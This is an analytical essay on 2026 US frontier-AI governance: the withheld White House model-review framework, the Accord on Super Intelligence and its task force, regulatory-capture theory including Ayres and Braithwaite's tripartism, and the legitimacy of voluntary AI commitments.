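The framework began with an order that the president nearly abandoned. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that he called off a signing ceremony on 21 May 2026 because he feared the text would get in the way of America's lead over China. Top AI executives had already received invitations. On 2 June he signed an order without a ceremony. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) described the two versions as nearly identical.

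The order itself is public and appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It asks officials to write a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before release, and certain "trusted partners" also get early access so they can strengthen their cyber defences. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* emphasises that the order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

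The director of the National Security Agency leads the decisions on which models qualify as "covered". The order classifies the tests of cyber abilities, and officials will share the threshold for a covered model only with developers and researchers "as appropriate". But the order doesn't classify the framework, so observers expected to see it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*.

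On Monday 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time, but would not say what it contained. Reports differ on what companies had seen by then. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given feedback on a draft. Semafor, citing people familiar with the plans, reported that those three companies and Meta had not yet seen any details ahead of a meeting the next day. Both reports could be true if the three companies had commented on an early draft and were waiting for the final version, but neither outlet offers that explanation.

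The White House briefed companies at staff level on 4 August. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, adds Google, but her source said only a handful of companies were in the room. Officials may have briefed companies in separate groups. Neither list includes a university, a union or a rights group.

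Nearly everything the public knows about the framework's contents comes from leaks. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. During the 30 days, covered models must stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them.

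Leaks are a poor substitute for the full text because they can leave important terms unclear. Axios wrote that "employees" would have limited access to a model during the review. Nolan took this to mean the developer's own staff, which anyone with the document could probably check quickly. If she is right, a company would have to restrict its own use of a new model for up to a month, a serious safety measure, whereas limiting government employees' access would be an ordinary precaution.

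### Why the White House withheld it

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* notes that the administration had no legal duty to publish the framework. The administration gave little explanation for keeping it private. An official told Axios that the White House would not "broadcast" things merely because they were unclassified. The White House has also argued that parts of the evaluation must stay secret and that tests related to national security could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. That is a decent reason to withhold the tests, but it doesn't explain why the rest of the document is secret.

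Protect Democracy, a non-profit that opposes abuses of presidential power, requested the framework under FOIA on 7 August. On 1 September it sued over what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (Berg, 2026, *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*). It later narrowed the request to the framework's text, the identities of the trusted partners, the legal authority for the scheme, and the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, a related clearinghouse. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) is the group's own account of the case.

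The government answered on 30 October with an index that describes each document without revealing it. It had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and refused to release any part of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a blog post that links to the official letter. The index lists a seven-page document dated 31 July with the title "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld it under three of FOIA's exemptions:

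- Exemption 1, for properly classified information;
- Exemption 3, for information that another law requires agencies to keep secret;
- Exemption 5, for privileged material such as internal advice and drafts.

The first of these is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, which implied the framework was unclassified. Perhaps only part of it is classified, or officials classified it later. Exemption 5 also fits poorly, because courts usually apply it to advice that comes before a decision, and the White House had called the framework complete and gone over it with companies that have their own interests. The government did not cite Exemption 4, which protects trade secrets, for this document. A judge can still read the records in private and order the release of any part the exemptions don't cover.

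### Who objected, and why

Some critics feared the framework would be too weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, said a rulebook for keeping companies from endangering the public "doesn't work" if only the companies can read it. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute said the public can't judge whether the benchmarks are any good or see which organisations are shaping the framework. Under the framework, neither the companies nor the government has to release a review's results, or even disclose that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Center for Democracy & Technology wrote to the White House to ask for publication.

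Free-market critics feared the reverse. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the scheme a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than Biden's policies. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute thought the June order was a step in the right direction, but worried that the NSA director had so much discretion that the government could "weaponize" it against a company it was fighting, such as Anthropic.

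Londoño had some reason to worry. Forlini recounts that in June the government used export controls to effectively take two of Anthropic's models off the market, and let them return only after the company improved their security. After that, a company may not feel entirely free to decline a voluntary review. Published criteria would at least help outsiders tell whether officials were treating one company worse than another.

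These critics disagree about how strict the rules should be but all demand publication, so that demand can't simply be a tactic for getting stricter rules. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

Legislators were not kept informed either. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bipartisan bill on frontier AI, wanted to move oversight to a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Representative Greg Casar accused the president of failing to keep Americans safe from AI. Senator Mark Warner had welcomed the June order but complained that the administration was redoing something it had hastily dismantled in its first year.

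Nolan reports that some small and open-source developers were unsure whether they could submit their models at all, and feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have the government's approval. If Axios's account is right, the framework includes a promise not to restrict open models after release, which would have partly reassured these developers if they had been able to read it.

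The large developers complained less. When the June order came out, Chris Lehane of OpenAI said safety frameworks should draw on "broad stakeholder input". By early September OpenAI had submitted its new Astra model for review, and Sam Altman called the process productive. He may well be right, but even a review that is productive for OpenAI could leave everyone else unable to judge it.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

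On 29 September, President Trump met technology executives over lunch at the White House, and at the end six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for artificial intelligence). The six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* describes the meeting as closed-door and says that Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, also took part.

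The accord asks each company for four layers of control, as summarised by the Hindustan Times:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including on cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep them from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the safeguards are working as intended.
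4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the controls and receives reports from the internal and external reviewers.

The companies also agreed to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The document mentions that laws or regulations might one day include these measures. It is not legally enforceable, but the president called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told journalists it was only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

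The guests who did not sign included Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir. Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir had all signed the White House commitments of 2023, so three of the earlier signatories were in the room but did not join the new accord. The reports don't explain why these guests didn't sign. Some may have thought the text was meant for other companies, though Nvidia, which is best known for its chips, did sign.

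The accord comes closest to giving outsiders a role through its external auditor, whose role is limited. According to reports on the text, the auditor checks whether a company's safeguards work as intended, so a company could pass with weak safeguards that work as designed. The auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the summaries mentions a duty to publish the findings.

The accord also leaves open who counts as a qualified auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor argues that rules would protect careful firms from being undercut by careless ones. Both have a commercial interest, since strict entry rules would favour established firms like theirs. They still have a point, because a company that can pick any auditor has a reason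 to pick a lenient one.

Outsiders can use the published text. Duball quoted its wording the next day in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and a shareholder can ask Meta which directors sit on its committee. But Duball also describes a pact between chief executives and the president, and no report mentions a draft that anyone else could comment on.

### The task force and its deadlines

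On 4 October the president announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members are Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

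All four are federal officials, so the advisory committee law almost certainly doesn't apply to the task force, even if it meets AI companies every week. But the president described broader duties, writing that it would coordinate the government's engagement with "Consumers, Public Interest Groups, Religious Organizations", infrastructure providers and AI companies, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Religious organisations are an addition, since none of the American meetings of 2023 and 2024 set aside places for them.

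Little so far suggests that the task force has engaged any of these groups except the companies. WORLD's *Federal task force assembles to enforce AI safety accords* (2026) reports that it first met on the evening of 15 October. Clayton said afterwards that it had set out a path for implementing the accord and was "in dialogue with those frontier labs". RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that it adopted a charter, but mentions no outreach to consumers, charities or churches. The task force may have met such groups without anyone reporting it. If so, it has missed an easy chance to show that it is doing what the president said it would.

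The task force asked the president's science council to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. The study could be the most open part of the process, because the council has to follow the advisory committee law. A rights group that can't get a meeting with Clayton could still send the council a statement.

The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If the count began on 4 October, the report is due on 1 February 2027. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing in the first announcements that gave the task force a role in enforcing the accord, and Senator Warner said nobody yet knew what authority Clayton's new role would have.

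On 3 December, members of the task force met the six signatories, with xAI now appearing as part of SpaceX, and the White House announced some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
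| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check. By the new year, reporters can ask each company for the name of its auditor. But the auditors may have little to measure the companies against at first, since the minimum standards are due a month after the auditors are hired. The standards are also internal, so each of the six companies could adopt a different set. And the accord commits companies only to aim for a board committee meeting in January, so a company that misses the date can claim it still complied.

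CNA's account of the meeting mentions only officials and companies. An outside evaluator such as METR might have helped by pointing out that the standards should come before the auditors, or by asking for a single minimum for all six.

### One secret text and one public one

| | Review framework | Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting | Closed briefings on 4 August | Closed meeting on 29 September |
| Participants | No official list; reporters named six large companies | Signatories public; reporters named some of the other guests |
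| Text | Withheld, apart from leaks | Published after signing |
| Evidence | Tests and threshold classified; no duty to publish results | No reported duty to publish audits |
| Reported role for outsiders in the drafting | None | None |

The accord informs outsiders, which is the lowest level of influence on a scale that runs up to a veto, and the framework doesn't even inform them. This affects enforcement, because anyone can cite the sentence a signatory signed if it has no auditor in January, while only the company and the government are likely to know if a company breaks the framework's rules on logs or storage.

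Yet the accord, which is public, is also the vaguer text. It is one page long and leaves most details to the companies, while the framework runs to seven pages and apparently has specific rules on access and storage. The companies therefore gave up less by publishing the accord than they might have by publishing the framework.

In both cases officials and companies settled the terms between themselves. The need for speed doesn't fully explain this, at least for the accord, because sixty-five days passed between its signing and the meeting that set its deadlines. That was long enough for a consultation like the one in British schools. The White House could have spent part of that time asking outsiders who should count as an independent auditor.

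## Whether outside groups keep regulators independent of companies

When officials and companies settle terms between themselves, nobody else can easily tell how hard the officials bargained. The officials may have got everything a reasonable person would ask for, or they may have let the companies write the text. Many people want outside groups to take part in the talks to prevent the second outcome. Whether these groups can prevent it depends less on their presence than on what they can see and how they can respond to it.

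### Capture, lobbying and expert advice

*Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* traces the modern debate about regulatory capture to a 1971 article by the economist George Stigler. In his classic case, established firms welcome strict rules because the rules keep competitors out. Later writers also count it as capture when companies get rules weakened or left unenforced.

Definitions of regulatory capture vary a lot. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a very broad one from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, under which capture is the process by which special interests affect anything the state does. That would include a union winning a safety rule. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, adopts a narrower and more useful definition, under which capture has occurred only if a policy goes against the public interest because industry influenced the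 people who made it.

Suppose officials want AI companies to report serious security failures within a day, and a developer says it needs a week to find out what happened. If an official confirms this with independent engineers and extends the deadline, she has relied on industry expertise for a good reason. If she listens to the developer but keeps the deadline, the developer has only lobbied her. She has been captured if a day was enough but she allows a week because she has nobody else to ask or hopes to work for the developer.

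An observer who sees only the new deadline can't tell whether the official took good advice or gave in. People also disagree about what the public interest is. When Wei's team asked experts what AI regulation should achieve, the experts named 14 different goals. Reiss (2012) argued that scholars should do less name-calling and study when close ties between an industry and its regulator help or harm the public.

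Companies can also allege regulatory capture to fight regulation, as the forum post *Reverse regulatory capture* describes. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some companies' complaints about capture for this reason, and cite research on Boston, where talk of capture helped justify deregulating the ride-for-hire industry.

### How companies gain influence

Most conversations between companies and officials are private, so Wei's team asked people who follow them closely. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Each interviewee saw a list of possible channels of influence and said which mattered most in AI policy at the time.

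| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose the race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Influence over academics | 10 | Funding laboratories that can't afford enough computing power |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Politicians wanting to be close to a famous executive |
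| Influence over the media | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | A venture capital firm's promise to fund sympathetic candidates |

Agenda-setting bears most directly on voluntary commitments. An executive at an American think tank said that announcements like the 2023 White House commitments in effect set the agenda for later regulation. If so, outside groups that wait for a bill before getting involved may find that companies have already chosen what it covers. Wei and colleagues add that such agenda-setting isn't always harmful, since self-regulation can work well.

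Staff also move between government and industry. Two interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who became a co-founder of the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act that would have covered Mistral. A third interviewee recalled that a top aide to Senator Schumer had gone to Microsoft, later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI Insight Forum. Neither story proves that anyone did a favour. Interviewees disagreed about how much such moves mattered in 2024, but several expected more such moves once there were rules to interpret.

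Companies sometimes pay for posts inside government too. One interviewee said that some roles have no public funding, so a third party has to pay for them. A congressional office may badly need an engineer and get excellent advice from one, but a former staffer thought that having more technical staff also made offices less likely to favour the strictest rules.

Most of the interviewees feared that industry would get weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. Most also thought that industry had not yet captured American policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about its influence. These are the opinions of a small group that Wei's team did not choose at random, and the list of channels may have prompted some answers. The count of 15 for agenda-setting measures how many interviewees considered it important, not how often it worked.

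Newer studies rely less on opinion, but they don't measure capture either. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They took 25 of the articles from a collection about capture and 75 from Reuters coverage around AI summits, and the results differ greatly between the two sets. Officials or executives who had moved between government and industry appeared in 24% of the first set and 5% of the second. Two people read each article, and before they discussed their disagreements, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. The team say they did not try to measure the extent of capture.

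Tran and colleagues tested whether companies overwhelm officials with technical evidence. They found little sign of this in 2,664 comments on AI submitted to American agencies. In comments of equal length, civil society groups cited about 2.3 times as many sources as businesses, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. So outside groups do bring officials evidence that companies leave out. But this evidence is mostly published, and a company's main advantage is its unpublished knowledge of its own models. It can also share that knowledge in private meetings, which Tran's team could not include in its count.

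### A third party to the bargain

A regulator who deals with the same firm for years learns when to trust it. She can then overlook an honest mistake, and the firm has less reason to hide the next one. But the same familiarity makes regulatory capture easier. To reduce that risk, governments can rotate staff, limit officials' discretion or give one agency several industries to oversee, but these measures also make trust harder to build.

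Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite suggested another solution in their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They wanted to make a public interest group a third party to the bargain between regulator and firm, and to give it three powers:

1. to see the information the regulator has;
2. to sit at the table when the regulator and the firm negotiate;
3. to sue the firm, as the regulator could.

They called this tripartism. Braithwaite writes in *Responsive regulation* that without a third party, regulation "will be captured and corrupted by money power".

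The power to sue has a precedent in the US False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a contractor for defrauding the government and keep part of any money recovered. In *Tripartism*, the article behind the proposal, Ayres and Braithwaite (1991) noted that Congress had recently revived this kind of suit and that many cases had followed, mostly against defence contractors.

Their argument is based on a game in which a firm first chooses to comply or evade, and a regulator then chooses to be flexible or strict. In an illustrative scoring, each side gets 4 points if the firm complies and the regulator is flexible, and 2 if the firm evades and the regulator is strict. If the firm evades a flexible regulator, or the regulator is strict with a compliant firm, the side taking advantage gets 5 and the other gets 0.

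An official who cares only about her own points will be strict whatever the firm does, because strictness earns her 5 points instead of 4 if the firm complies and 2 instead of 0 if it evades. The firm expects this, so it evades, and both end up with 2 points.

Ayres and Braithwaite model a captured regulator as one who gives weight to the firm's points as well as her own. Suppose she gives the firm's points 30% of the weight and her own 70%. If the firm complies, being flexible is worth 4 to her and being strict 3.5, so she is flexible. If it evades, being flexible is worth 1.5 and being strict 2, so she is strict. The firm therefore does best by complying. At 50%, however, she is flexible even when the firm evades, because being flexible is then worth 2.5 to her and being strict 2.

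| Weight on the firm's points | If the firm complies | If the firm evades | What the firm does | Points for firm and regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Strict | Strict | Evades | 2 and 2 |
| 30% | Flexible | Strict | Complies | 4 and 4 |
| 50% | Flexible | Flexible | Evades | 5 and 0 |

So a little sympathy for the firm can help everyone, while too much lets it do as it likes. Ayres and Braithwaite concluded, to their own surprise, that some forms of capture are desirable. (Wei's team would not call the 30% case capture at all, because the public doesn't lose.)

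A firm and a regulator can also learn to cooperate without that sympathy if they expect to meet again. With these numbers, each has to value the next meeting more than a third as much as the present one. Rotating staff makes the same people less likely to meet again, so it weakens this kind of cooperation too. A third party could instead make it risky for the firm to exploit the official while she stays in her post.

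### When capture stops paying

A firm that wants lax oversight has to weigh what it gains against the chance that someone finds out. Call the gain *G*, the cost of the favours *s*, and the loss if a third party exposes the arrangement *F*. If exposure happens with probability *q*, capture pays only if

*G* − *s* > *qF*.

If *G* is 10, *s* is 2 and *F* is 40, the firm keeps 8 after paying for the favours. That is 20% of *F*, so capture is unprofitable once *q* exceeds 0.2.

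A group can expose a bad deal only if it gets the relevant documents, notices the problem in them, and convinces a court or the public. If the chances of these steps are 80%, 50% and 60%, the chance of exposure, *q*, is their product, 0.24. The firm then expects to lose 9.6 to keep 8.

If the group had no right to see the regulator's information and got the documents only when somebody leaked them, one time in fifty, *q* would fall to 0.006 and the expected loss to about a quarter of a point. The group may still attend every meeting, but it will hear only what the company and the officials choose to discuss in front of it. If a developer's tests showed that a safeguard fails and nobody mentions them, a rights group won't learn of the failure by attending. For the same reason, outsiders had little chance of spotting a favour in the review framework that the White House finished in August 2026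 and kept secret.

The size of *F* matters just as much, because if the firm loses less than 8 from exposure, it still gains from capture even when it is certain to be caught. Ayres and Braithwaite were writing about regulators who enforce laws, so their group could take a firm to court. A group that catches a company breaking a voluntary commitment may only be able to publicise the breach, unless consumer law applies. Outsiders with information and a place in negotiations could therefore discover bad deals without being able to deter them.

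### Three ways it can go wrong

Companies can capture outside groups too. Some of Wei's interviewees thought companies could influence think tanks much as they influence universities. In the example, if a donation of 1 point makes the group less keen to look and cuts *q* from 0.24 to 0.1, the firm keeps 7 after its spending and expects to lose only 4, so the firm again gains from capture. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of Ayres and Braithwaite, argues that they did not take the subtle influence of interest groups seriously enough, and that their remedies were therefore unlikely to work.

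A group can also put its own interests first even when no company influences it. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AI threatens the incomes of teachers, doctors, lawyers, media companies and many others, who could try to sway a central regulator. A lawyers' association might sincerely warn about bad legal advice from chatbots while also wanting less competition. *Empowering Stakeholders* supports experiments with collaborative regulation only where the representatives answer to the people they speak for.

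To guard against capture of the third party, Ayres and Braithwaite argue that other groups should be able to challenge it and take its place. Suppose two groups have the same access, and each has a 24% chance of exposing a bad deal. If the firm buys off one of them, the chance that at least one exposes the deal is still about 32%. Buying off both lowers this to 19%, but the firm has then spent 4 points and keeps only 6, less than its expected loss of 7.6. This works only if the groups are independent, so two charities with the same main donor may be little better than one.

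A rival group does not always have to attend committee meetings. In the early 1980s, when one of the two authors worked at the Australian Federation of Consumer Organisations, the federation could staff only about 50 of the national standards body's committees at a time. It sometimes declined a seat but asked for the drafts and minutes so that it could join later. It also trusted the standards body to warn it when consumers had something at stake, because the body knew that the federation would probably learn of it anyway and make trouble, a threat that depended on the federation being able to find out.

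Someone still has to choose which groups get access. American environmental officials tried negotiating rules with companies and outside groups in the 1980s, and critics complained of a "closed shop". Ayres and Braithwaite mention two ways to involve the public in the choice. Political parties could say in their election platforms which groups they would consult, or every citizen could get a voucher to give to a group. Under the voucher system, the groups would receive public money, and those with the most vouchers would get official status. Both methods seem slow for AI, though a government could at least set a fixed term for each group and let others apply.

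The group could also block good bargains. For example, a developer might find a dangerous flaw in its model and report it, and officials might give it a month to fix the flaw without a penalty. A campaign group that treats all leniency as corruption might denounce the officials, who would then be stricter next time. The developer would then be more likely to hide a flaw. In the game, both sides would drop from 4 points back to 2.

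This is a good reason not to give outsiders a veto. A right to sue does less damage, because a judge can throw out a weak case, though even a weak case can frighten an official. Consulting outsiders early would also help, because those who raise their objections then have less reason to wreck the agreement later. One of Wei's interviewees thought the stage before anyone has written a draft might matter most.

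Finally, an outside group can make a bad deal look better. If a company can say that a consumer group took part in the negotiations, it may persuade reporters not to investigate further, which lowers *q* for everyone else. Some groups that took part in the EU's code of practice feared this but stayed. An outside group needs to be able to publish a dissent, and it needs enough information to know when to do so.

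It is unclear how often any of this happens in practice. Ayres and Braithwaite called their case "purely theoretical" and asked others to find out where it holds. Nobody has yet tried giving outside groups all three powers for a frontier AI commitment.

### A self-regulatory organisation for AI

In 2026 several AI companies proposed to oversee one another. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called on 14 July for an American standards body for frontier AI. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that he modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. The industry funds FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working on such a body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic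 and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

The idea became more concrete in October, after six companies had signed the White House accord and the president had appointed Jay Clayton to lead his task force. Clayton used to chair the commission that supervises FINRA. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, published on 7 October, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, wrote that Clayton would probably let the six companies set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety standards and rules for responding to incidents.

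He thought nobody would trust the six to define safety and then judge themselves, so he proposed a second class of members that would include public interest groups, government laboratories, and hospitals and banks that use frontier AI. These members would advise on standards. If the organisation rejected their advice, they could object publicly or take the matter to an overseer chosen by the task force.

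This is a decent start on one of Ayres and Braithwaite's three powers, the seat at the table. The right to object publicly also makes it harder for the companies to claim a group's support for a standard it opposes. But a group can't tell from advising on a standard whether a company later met it. For that, it would need test results, audit reports and prompt notice of accidents. Nguyen suggests procedures for notifying the government of major incidents, and the public interest members could receive the same notices, with any dangerous details removed.

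The right to go to an overseer is much weaker than the right to sue. The overseer would owe the job to a task force that reports to the president, who has ruled out federal regulation of AI, according to El Cronista. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. That would reduce political pressure on the overseer but would not by itself make it independent of the companies, particularly as Hassabis expects most of the money to come from industry.

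Nguyen's plan also makes the third party too easy for a company to win over, because civil society groups would nominate only one technology policy organisation to tell the companies which harms the groups consider worst. A single nominee is convenient for a busy committee, but two or three organisations with different donors and fixed terms would be safer.

Smaller developers could serve as rivals of another kind, since they understand the technology and have a reason to watch for favours to the largest firms. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has already accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez has an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but Birhane's team, who have no such interest, also count standard-setting by a consortium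 without other stakeholders as a mechanism of capture.

The comparison with FINRA is weakest on penalties. American law generally requires stockbrokers to belong to FINRA, which can fine its members or expel them from the business. Nguyen also credits FINRA's legitimacy to its thousands of members and the public interest directors on its board, while the AI organisation would start with six companies. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the accord behind the organisation provides for no public authority that could receive reports or impose sanctions. Nguyen expects the task force to consider whether the organisation needs the backing of an executive order or a law. Until it has that backing, even a well-informed outside group could do little more than publicise a failure, and a company that disliked the publicity could leave.

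## What makes a voluntary commitment legitimate

Vinh Nguyen expected that nobody would trust six AI companies to define safety and then judge themselves. He could be right even if the companies did both well, because people are sometimes wrong, in either direction, about what deserves acceptance.

### Deserving acceptance and getting it

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane distinguished two kinds of legitimacy in a 2006 article on international bodies such as the World Trade Organization. They described normative legitimacy as the right to rule, and perceived legitimacy as a widespread belief in that right.

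They proposed three tests of normative legitimacy. An institution must not violate basic human rights, it must do more good than any realistic alternative, and it must roughly do what it claims. It must also release enough information for outsiders to check.

A voluntary commitment doesn't govern anyone, but the tests still apply to it fairly well. The White House commitments of 2023 probably did more good than any realistic alternative at the time, since a divided Congress was not about to pass a law. If Congress were ready to pass a better law, the same commitments would fail that test. The commitments did worse on whether companies' conduct matched their claims, because the average signatory met only about half of the indicators Wang's team checked.

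In 1995 the sociologist Mark Suchman defined legitimacy as a general perception that what an organisation does is proper by the norms of its society. An organisation can therefore stray far from those norms and remain legitimate if nobody notices. According to Suchman, people may accept an organisation because they benefit from it, because they think it is doing right, or because they are so used to it that they can't imagine anything else. An office that relies on a chatbot may accept the maker's safety promises mostly because the chatbot is useful, and that acceptance could disappear when a better chatbot becomes available.

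An AI company can have either kind of legitimacy without the other. A small developer could publish strict thresholds, let university researchers check its tests, and stop training any model that crosses a threshold. It would deserve acceptance, though few people outside the field would have heard of it. A famous developer could neglect half of the commitments it signed at the White House and still have the public's trust because it signed them.

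### Who takes part, how the process runs, and what comes of it

In a 1999 book on the European Union, the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf divided legitimacy into two kinds. Input legitimacy comes from government *by* the people, who take part in decisions or choose those who do, while output legitimacy comes from government *for* the people, which solves their problems. In 2013 Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which depends on how decisions are made and carried out, such as whether officials work openly and answer for what they do.

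The UN Global Dialogue in Geneva had high input legitimacy because many countries and groups took part, but little output legitimacy because its conclusions required nothing of developers. The EU's code of practice also had high input legitimacy, but the missing workshop minutes weakened its throughput legitimacy. The secret American review framework of 2026 could have only output legitimacy. If a review found that a model could attack a power grid and the developer fixed the problem before release, the public would be safer, even though no outsider had taken part or could read the rules.

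Schmidt thought that input and output can partly make up for each other. People may accept a decision they had no part in if it works, or a mediocre result if they chose it. Throughput, she thought, is different: a well-run process can't make up for a bad result, but a corrupt or secretive one can discredit a good result. If she is right, hiding the minutes of a meeting on AI safety could damage even a strong commitment, though publishing them will do little for a weak one.

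### Whether a company's own promise needs anyone else's approval

All this may seem irrelevant to a promise that binds only the company that makes it. Someone who promises to give up smoking doesn't need the neighbours' approval. A company that promises to guard its model weights likewise takes on a duty without imposing one on anyone else, and it could have promised nothing. If critics complain about every promise they did not help to write, companies may make fewer promises.

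One reply runs as follows:

1. The promise helps decide how much risk other people bear.
2. The promise can delay a law or take its place.
3. Governments endorse the promise.
4. If a decision does any of these things, it is not purely the company's business, and other people can reasonably ask for a justification and a chance to respond.

Even if all of this is true, it entitles people to reasons and a hearing, but not to a veto. How much of it is true varies from one commitment to another.

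Suppose a developer promises not to release a model if tests put the yearly chance of its helping to cause an epidemic above 1 in 1,000. The promise itself wrongs nobody, because the release creates the risk, and without the promise the developer might have tolerated 1 in 100. But in making the promise, the company also announces which risks it is prepared to impose, and the people who would catch the disease may think that 1 in 1,000 is far too high. They have an interest in that threshold for the same reason that they have an interest in the release.

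The Seoul commitments require many decisions like this, because they leave each company to say which severe risks would be "intolerable". Most of the White House promises don't involve such decisions. Rewarding people who report faults or paying to train students, for example, exposes nobody to a new risk, so the smoker's defence works well for those promises.

### Whether voluntary promises hold back the law

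Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested the claim about delay in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, using experiments on three groups that demand environmental regulation: voters, activists and government officials. The experiments measured how each group responded to voluntary environmental programmes, in which companies restrain their own behaviour. Audubon, the bird conservation group, helped with the study of activists. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, a later article on the same question, reports that the team looked at support for government regulation on six environmental issues.

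Relatively modest voluntary programmes dissuaded citizens, activists and politicians from seeking much stricter rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. In a 2019 article for Stanford's business school, Malhotra explained that a firm can try to signal to these groups that it is already solving the problem, so costly regulation is unnecessary. One of his examples is the stock market "circuit breaker", which halts trading and may keep the government from imposing a tax.

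Two of these results weaken the case for wider participation in AI commitments. Governments usually count it as a success when more companies sign, but Malhotra and colleagues found that people lost the most interest in a law when every company took part. Activists also relaxed their demands. An environmental group that hears about a modest promise may settle for it, so a government can't assume that inviting campaigners will keep up the pressure for legislation.

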